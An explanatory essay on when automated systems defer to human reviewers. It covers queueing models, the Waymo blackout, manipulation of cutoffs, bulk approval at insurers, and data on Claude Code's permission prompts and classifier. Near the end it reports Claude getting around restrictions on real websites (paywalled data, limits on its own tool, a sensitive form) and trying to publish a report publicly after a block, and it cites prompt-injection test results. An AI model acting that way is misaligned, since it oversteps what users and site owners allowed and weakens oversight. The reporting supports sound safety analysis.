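Most theories of deferral assume that a reviewer decides each case immediately. Lykouris and Weng point out that Facebook had about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or four million posts per reviewer each month. A harmful post does damage while it waits for review, and each new post in the queue makes others wait longer.

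Platforms typically use two fixed thresholds, like the German screening system, and send reviewers the posts that score in between. But a post can be borderline on average without being worth a review. Take two types of post:

- Half the posts of type A do 0.2 units of harm an hour if they stay up, and the other half do 0.2 units of good. The average is zero, but the wrong decision never costs much. Keeping them all loses 0.1 units an hour per post.
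- Nine in ten posts of type B do 1 unit of good an hour, and the tenth does 5 units of harm. On average they do 0.4 units of good, so the model keeps them, which loses 0.5 units an hour per post.

Type A is closer to the borderline, but a review of type B prevents five times as much harm.

Fixed thresholds also send too many posts to reviewers on busy days and too few on quiet ones. Lykouris and Weng's system instead sends a post to a reviewer when

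β × *r* × ℓ ≥ *Q*.

Here *r* is the hourly loss from the model's better option, ℓ is the number of hours people will see the post, and *Q* is the number of posts of that type already waiting. The weight β sets the balance between preventing errors and avoiding delay. If β is 0.1 and people see each post for 100 hours, the system accepts a new post of type B if at most five of that type are waiting, and a new post of type A if at most one is.

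Lykouris and Weng prove that under this rule, the average shortfall compared with an ideal system grows only with the square root of how long posts stay up, so making posts last four times as long doubles the shortfall. If only the model or only reviewers make the decisions, the shortfall can grow in proportion to that time, so it could quadruple.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* derives the best boundary for a system with a single queue. It should defer a case if the expected cost of the model's error is greater than the cost of the review plus the cost of the extra waiting. In the main experiments, an error costs 1, a review costs 0.25 and each waiting case costs 0.03 per round. The experts finish one case in 35% of rounds. For the last case of the day, with *b* cases already waiting, the system should defer if the model's chance of being right is below

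1 − [0.25 + 0.03 × (*b* + 0.65)/0.35].

The fraction is the average number of rounds the new case will have to wait.

| Cases already waiting | Defer if the model's chance of being right is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 1 | 61% |
| 3 | 44% |
| 5 | 27% |
| 7 | 9% |

The best boundary stays at or below 69% all day, because cases that arrive later may have to wait too. When experts were very slow, policies that ignored the queue filled it in about half of all rounds and had more than 200 times the regret of the best policy that accounted for it. Ignoring the queue did no harm when experts answered immediately.

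These studies assume that reviewers are always right, even with a long queue. Real reviewers may hurry or tire as work piles up, which would be another reason to defer fewer cases to them. The argument against deferring less is that a claimant shouldn't lose the chance of a human decision because she applied on a busy day. An office could guarantee review for serious refusals and vary the boundary only for other cases, but those cases would then have to absorb all the variation in demand.

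### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless taxis in the city treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they have made the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests for confirmation arrived together that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

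Waymo told a city hearing that early in the power cut its cars crossed junctions where the traffic lights were out and continued their trips, The Voice of San Francisco reports. By evening, the growing number of requests had overloaded the system, and some cars stood still at junctions. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, at least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. The surge in requests also made Waymo slower to answer its hotline for emergency crews.

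In January 2026 a Waymo representative told the state regulator that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company would not say how many cars had stalled.

The same rule had worked during smaller power cuts. This time a single cause made many cars uncertain at once, and average demand is a poor guide to how many staff such an event requires. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote workers were on duty worldwide in February 2026. Suppose a team can answer 100 requests a minute. Most cars wait very little when 90 requests arrive each minute, but at 130 the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After an hour, a new request waits 18 minutes behind 1,800 others.

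Waiting also did more harm than it does in a benefit office, because a stopped car blocks the road for everyone else. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if remote workers handle each car separately.

Waymo responded by leaving more decisions to the cars. It is giving them information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This fits queueing theory, in which a backlog makes deferring to a human less worthwhile. But it reduces human checks in the unusual conditions for which the company introduced them. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars can cope, though the company gives no figure for how often a remote worker prevented a mistake. Waymo could keep more remote workers on call for emergencies, but they would have little to do on most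 days.

Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, argued that the episode showed remote assistance needs regulation, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Waymo cars were involved in more gridlock during the city's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, though the cause may have been different. Mayor Daniel Lurie then called for statewide standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies, ABC7 San Francisco reported in *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026).

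### Applicants near a cutoff

Some people have reasons to move the boundary deliberately, though nobody did so in the cases above. Colombia gives each household a poverty score, and those below a cutoff qualify for subsidised health insurance and other benefits. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found that after local officials learned the scoring formula in the late 1990s, an implausibly large number of households began to score just below the cutoff.

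A pile-up like this shows that someone altered the data, but not that the applicants did. Camacho and Conover found more manipulation where local elections were closely contested, which suggests that politicians did it to win votes. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) gives more direct evidence about applicants. For that study, Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight paid people in Kenya according to how an algorithm classified their smartphone use, and people changed their behaviour to earn more. A rule that accounted for how hard each behaviour was to change led to better decisions than an ordinary rule.

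People who change their behaviour to meet a rule are not always cheating. Paying off a debt to reach a credit cutoff makes a borrower safer, but moving the debt into a cousin's name does not.

When a system defers some cases, applicants may also try to choose who decides. If a computer can only approve claims, as with Scottish Child Payment, a dishonest applicant will want a claim that looks so routine that no case worker reads it. If reviewers are more generous than the model, an applicant will want to look unusual. People with technical skills can attack a learned rejector by making small changes to a case that send it to whichever decision-maker they prefer.

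Looking for a pile-up of scores on one side of a cutoff is an easy defence because it doesn't require knowing the right decision for any individual case. If about 40 claims a month normally score just below the cutoff and 40 just above it, a month with 10 below and 70 above is almost certainly not chance. A pile-up also invalidates the regression discontinuity method for measuring the effect of deferral, because cases on the two sides of the cutoff are no longer alike.

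Other defences have bigger drawbacks. Keeping the formula secret makes it harder to game, but also makes it harder for an honest claimant to challenge a mistake. An office could rely only on facts it can verify with employers or banks, but it might then lose some useful predictors. Sending a random share of claims from just above the cutoff to reviewers makes gaming riskier, but delays some honest claimants.

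### Staff who re-enter the data

Staff who enter the data can move a case across the boundary themselves. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Tobias Berg, Manju Puri and Jörg Rocholl, 2020) examined more than 240,000 loan applications at a large European bank. Loan officers, whom the bank rewarded for the volume of loans they made, entered each applicant's details into a model that produced a rating. When an application fell short of the cutoff, officers often re-entered it with different figures until it passed.

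Loans that had needed several attempts defaulted more often than their final ratings predicted, which suggests that not all of these changes made the data more accurate. Some could still have been honest corrections, since an officer has more reason to look for a missing source of income when an application narrowly fails than when it passes easily.

Although the bank's model used only recorded facts, officers could still exercise discretion by altering the data. The bank was less likely to notice this than an open override of the rating, because an altered application counts as an ordinary automatic approval. Altered figures can also damage the next model if the bank trains it on them.

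To detect this, a bank can save every version of an application and send a reviewer any that crosses the cutoff only after a change. If that happened with 500 of 10,000 applications, the reviews would take 125 hours at fifteen minutes each and would delay some applications with honest corrections. Officers who know the cutoff might also work out the figures they need before typing anything. Paying officers for loans that customers repay would address the motive, but a bank can take years to learn which loans those are.

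### Agencies that alter the tool

The organisation that owns a tool can change it to get the decisions it wants. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a risk assessment tool since 2012 to recommend which migrants to detain. Evans and Koulish (2020) were the first to obtain the tool's algorithm and make its method public, in *Manipulating Risk*.

Until the agency changed the tool on 5 June 2017, it could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. After the change, it could no longer recommend release, referred cases to supervisors two-thirds less often, and recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

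*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compares decisions just before and just after that date. The share of people released, including those released on bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. The tool now made many more recommendations to detain, but officers overrode them only slightly more often than before. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who decided to release someone.

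Officers overrode the new tool about as often as the old one, but the override rate alone is not a reliable measure of how much they trusted either. Before the change, Hausman reports, they overrode recommendations to release well over half the time and almost never overrode recommendations to detain. They may have been responding more to what their superiors wanted than to their confidence in the tool, since ICE officers answer to supervisors, unlike the independent judges in the bail studies.

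The agency could reply that a government is entitled to detain more people and that changing the software is an efficient way to carry out that policy. Hausman objects mainly to the lack of transparency, because the public can debate an announced policy but may take years to discover a change inside a risk tool. ICE also changed the tool's flight-risk scores, and his data don't let him separate the effect of that change from the effect of the changed recommendations.

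An agency could guard against this by publishing the date and content of every change to the tool's thresholds and to the recommendations it can make. It could also run the old version on new cases for a while and publish how often the two versions disagree. The extra computing would cost little. Publishing the full formula could help people manipulate their scores, as in Colombia, but knowing that the tool can no longer recommend release doesn't help a migrant do that.

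### Firms whose reviewers approve in bulk

A firm can also leave the boundary where it is and make the human review meaningless. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, 2023) describes how the American health insurer used software to compare each claim's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments it accepted for that diagnosis. The software passed mismatches to a company doctor to sign off. According to the report, doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

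Cigna disputed the report, saying that the software was a simple sorting tool that sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures, and that no patient went without care because the checks took place after treatment. Patients could still receive a bill, however. If the list of accepted treatments is right, reading each file may add little. But then the firm is relying on the list, and the doctor's signature gives the false impression that the doctor read the file.

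Doctors spend 100 hours on 300,000 decisions at 1.2 seconds each, but would spend 25,000 hours at five minutes each. A firm can therefore save a lot of their time by having them sign decisions without reviewing them. Appeals don't correct much of this. An internal Cigna document estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal such a refusal, according to the same report.

Managers can also suppress overrides by setting targets. In 2023 the news site STAT reported that a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, another large insurer, told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. UnitedHealth said the tool was only a guide and did not decide coverage. If STAT's account is right, a low override rate there would measure how well staff met the target, not how accurate the algorithm was.

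People who supervise AI agents can slip into bulk approval by habit, even if no policy calls for it. When a firm profits from bulk approval, its own figures are weak evidence that its reviewers are checking anything. Since 2025 California has required a licensed clinician to decide whether treatment is medically necessary, but a license doesn't ensure that the clinician checks each case, since the doctors at Cigna were also licensed. If a rule set a minimum time for each case, reviewers could easily satisfy it by leaving files open on a screen.

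The results of an outside audit would be harder to fake. A regulator could have independent doctors review 500 randomly chosen refusals without knowing the original outcome, which would take about 42 hours at five minutes each. If the doctors would have paid many of the claims, the insurer would have to improve the list or give its reviewers time to read the files.

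## Usage records of AI agents that ask before acting

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act, such as by editing files, running commands or sending messages. One request can lead to hundreds of actions, and before each one the system has to decide whether to proceed or check with the user. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published detailed records of these checks in Claude Code, its agent for programmers.

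### One task, step by step

Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the Claude Code documentation, describes two main ways to run the agent. In manual mode, the agent shows the user a permission prompt before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the internet. In auto mode, now the default, a second model called the classifier reviews actions in the user's place.

Suppose a programmer asks the agent to fix a bug in an online shop's delivery charges.

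| Step | Manual mode | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Read the shop's code | Runs | Runs |
| Edit the faulty file | Prompts the user | Runs, because the edit is inside the project and easy to undo |
| Run the shop's tests, which the user approved in advance | Runs | Runs |
| Post an error log on a public website | Prompts the user | Classifier blocks it |
| Put the new version on the live site | Prompts the user | Classifier blocks it, unless the user specifically asked for it |

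Claude Code users can write rules that always allow a type of action, always block it or always require the user's approval. Anthropic explains that Claude Code, rather than the model, enforces these rules, so they hold whatever the model tries to do. The model can also choose whether to ask a question. For example, if the code doesn't show whether large orders should still get free delivery, the agent can stop and ask the programmer, or it can guess.

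When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. An early version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, so a session would need about 5,000 such actions to reach 20 blocks by chance alone. But Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, so false alarms probably come in clusters.

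### How often users approve

Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives 93%. Neither post explains how the company counted, so the approval rate may not have risen. Users reject plans, in which the agent describes what it intends to do before starting, much more often (39%).

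Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that lets the agent run some commands without asking. Many of these rules were broad enough to let it run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

The 97% approval rate could mean that the prompts interrupt people over harmless actions, or that people have stopped reading them. The rate alone can't show which, just as an exception rate can't show whether the exceptions were right. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who judged every prompt correctly would still approve 99.9% of them.

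The higher rejection rate for plans could mean that people read them more carefully, but it could also be because a plan offers more to disagree with than a command to list some files.

Good evidence suggests that most approval prompts concern harmless actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified only 0.8% of 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models as irreversible. A system that prompted before every action would therefore interrupt people about 125 times for each action they couldn't undo. Some reversible actions still do damage before anyone notices, so this ratio overstates how many prompts are unnecessary, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion.

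### What happens when a prompt is dangerous

To find out whether people read the prompts, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to take part in a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
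|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89% of them. Showing every command to a tester as well as the classifier would have raised the number caught only from 937 to 943, because the testers caught just 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed.

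Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop suggests that testers tired of the prompts, although those who went through more prompts may have been hastier from the start. But tiredness can't be the main reason testers missed dangerous commands, because they missed about five in six even early in a session. Automation bias could account for some of those early misses, since each prompt shows an action that the agent has already chosen.

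The experiment probably understates how careful programmers are with their own work. The testers used a practice environment where deleting a database had no consequences for them, whereas a programmer who recognises the name of a live system has a reason to stop. However, people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated.

The two readings also support each other, because people who find that nearly every prompt is harmless learn to approve without reading. If an agent takes 10,000 actions and ten are dangerous, a person who sees a prompt for each and does as well as the testers would stop one or two of the ten. A classifier that catches 89% of dangerous actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones would stop about nine and wrongly block about 40. If a person then reviewed only those 49, nearly one in five would be dangerous, so a 97% approval rate would be strong evidence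 that people weren't reading the prompts. The same rate across all 10,000 wouldn't show this, because almost all of those actions are harmless.

A developer could find out whether users read approval prompts, and whether they need them, with the same checks that an office can use on its reviewers. Experts would audit a random sample of approved actions blind, and the developer would plant harmless fake prompts among the real ones, with users' consent. If users catch most of the fakes and the experts would have refused almost nothing, people are reading prompts that they don't need. If users miss the fakes, they aren't reading. The developer could then give a random group of users far fewer prompts. If users miss fakes because they get too many prompts, that group should catch a larger share.

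### The classifier's errors

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at more length about whatever the first flagged. Anthropic tested an early version on actions from its staff's sessions and on artificial attempts to leak data.

| | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
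| Real actions beyond what the user wanted, allowed (of 52) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks allowed (of 1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the number of the agent's real oversteps that get through. With only 52 examples of these oversteps, the true share that gets through could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Judging consent depends partly on knowing what the user wants, and the user knows that better than any classifier could, even though they may be a poor judge of whether a command is dangerous. This would also explain why people push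 back on plans, which are mostly about what they want, but approve commands readily, since those are mostly technical.

The early post advised against replacing careful human review with auto mode on important systems, and called the change "arguably a regression" for people who approve each action carefully. The later experiment suggests that few people do. But Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, points out that a classifier that catches 89% of dangerous commands still lets 11% through. He agrees that constant prompts don't make people behave safely, but worries more about attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads.

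Anthropic hired a firm, Trajectory Labs, to test this last risk in July 2026. The firm also tested OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which has its own automatic reviewer, and made 720 attempts against each model. According to Anthropic, none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with automatic review and 19.03% without it. Only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models without a classifier, so the test provides little evidence of how much Anthropic's classifier adds. OpenAI's reviewer seems to have stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

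besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a second-hand summary of a stress test with a much less favourable result. The test's prompts varied in how clearly they stated the request and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode stopped only 27 of the 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and it also stopped 22 of 111 acceptable ones. The test used an older model, Sonnet 4.6, and many of its requests were deliberately vague. It also counted every action, perhaps including project edits that never reach the classifier. Still, the gap between missing 81% and missing 11% means that the error rate depends heavily on which actions the tester chooses.

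Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is one of the few measures of outcomes, but a model graded the sessions, and users chose their own mode. Those who kept manual approval may have done so because they were working on riskier systems.

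### Experience and interruptions

Users give the agent more freedom as they get used to it, but they also interrupt it more. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. A turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next. New users interrupt 5% of turns, and experienced users interrupt about 9%.

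Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents but have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, a change from deferral to override. This conclusion is reasonable, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and people who had bad results early on may have stopped using the product.

Most interruptions have little to do with danger. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which is often private information. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users can also interrupt an agent only while they are watching it, so someone who leaves one running overnight can't step in, and even a user at the screen may see a deletion only after it has happened.

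Among agents that other companies built, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. If the boundary were based on risk, human involvement would usually rise with complexity. Complex tasks have more steps, which makes approving each one tedious, so the effort of approval seems to affect where people draw the line as much as the risk does.

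All these figures come from a company that sells the agent and benefits if customers trust it to work alone. Claude also did most of the classification, such as rating how complex a task was or whether a person was involved, and it tended to label tasks as having human involvement when they had none. Agents are unusually easy to supervise in programming, because a programmer can test the result and undo most mistakes. Someone who asks an agent to draft a contract or pay suppliers may have no quick way to check its work.

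### Whether agents know when to ask

An agent that stopped to ask at the right moments would need few prompts, because its questions would show which decisions needed human judgment. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
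|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Anthropic takes the model's more frequent questions on complex tasks as a sign that it has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may still stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. Even an agent that asked at random points would ask more often on long tasks, because they take more steps. The records don't show what would have happened if the agent had guessed, so we can't tell from them whether asking helped.

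A direct test would give an agent pairs of tasks that are identical except that one leaves out a necessary fact. A good agent would ask about the incomplete version and carry out the complete one without asking. If the agent also stated its confidence before acting, the tester could check its calibration. Language models can be badly calibrated, as *To Defer or Not to Defer?* found with medical exam questions.

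How often an agent asks also depends on its settings. Anthropic notes that auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. The published figures on questions date from before auto mode became the default, so Claude may now ask fewer, even if the model has become better at identifying gaps in its knowledge.

### Agents that met a restriction and carried on

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes cases where Claude did things on real websites that nobody had intended. In most of them, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. For example, it reached data that a website had put behind a fee or an access token, and it bypassed limits on one of its own tools. In another kind of case, it submitted a sensitive form. Some of the websites belonged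 to American government agencies, which Anthropic notified. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

"Most" refers to the cases Anthropic chose to describe, not to how Claude usually behaves. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the report doesn't reveal how many incidents Anthropic found, how many transcripts it checked or how often the behaviour occurred across all runs. A search for incidents also leaves out every run in which the model met a restriction and stopped. The report therefore shows that an agent's own judgment can fail to keep it within its restrictions, but not how often this happens.

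Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. Rijo writes that the tools blocked every case in the report. Anthropic built them after seeing those cases, so this result is to be expected.

The same weakness affects auto mode, in which an agent is instructed to look for another route after a block. Often the user wants this. If uploading a report to a company drive fails, saving it locally is a sensible alternative. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude instead tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next. Both alternatives let the task continue, but the agent has to recognise which one the user would refuse.
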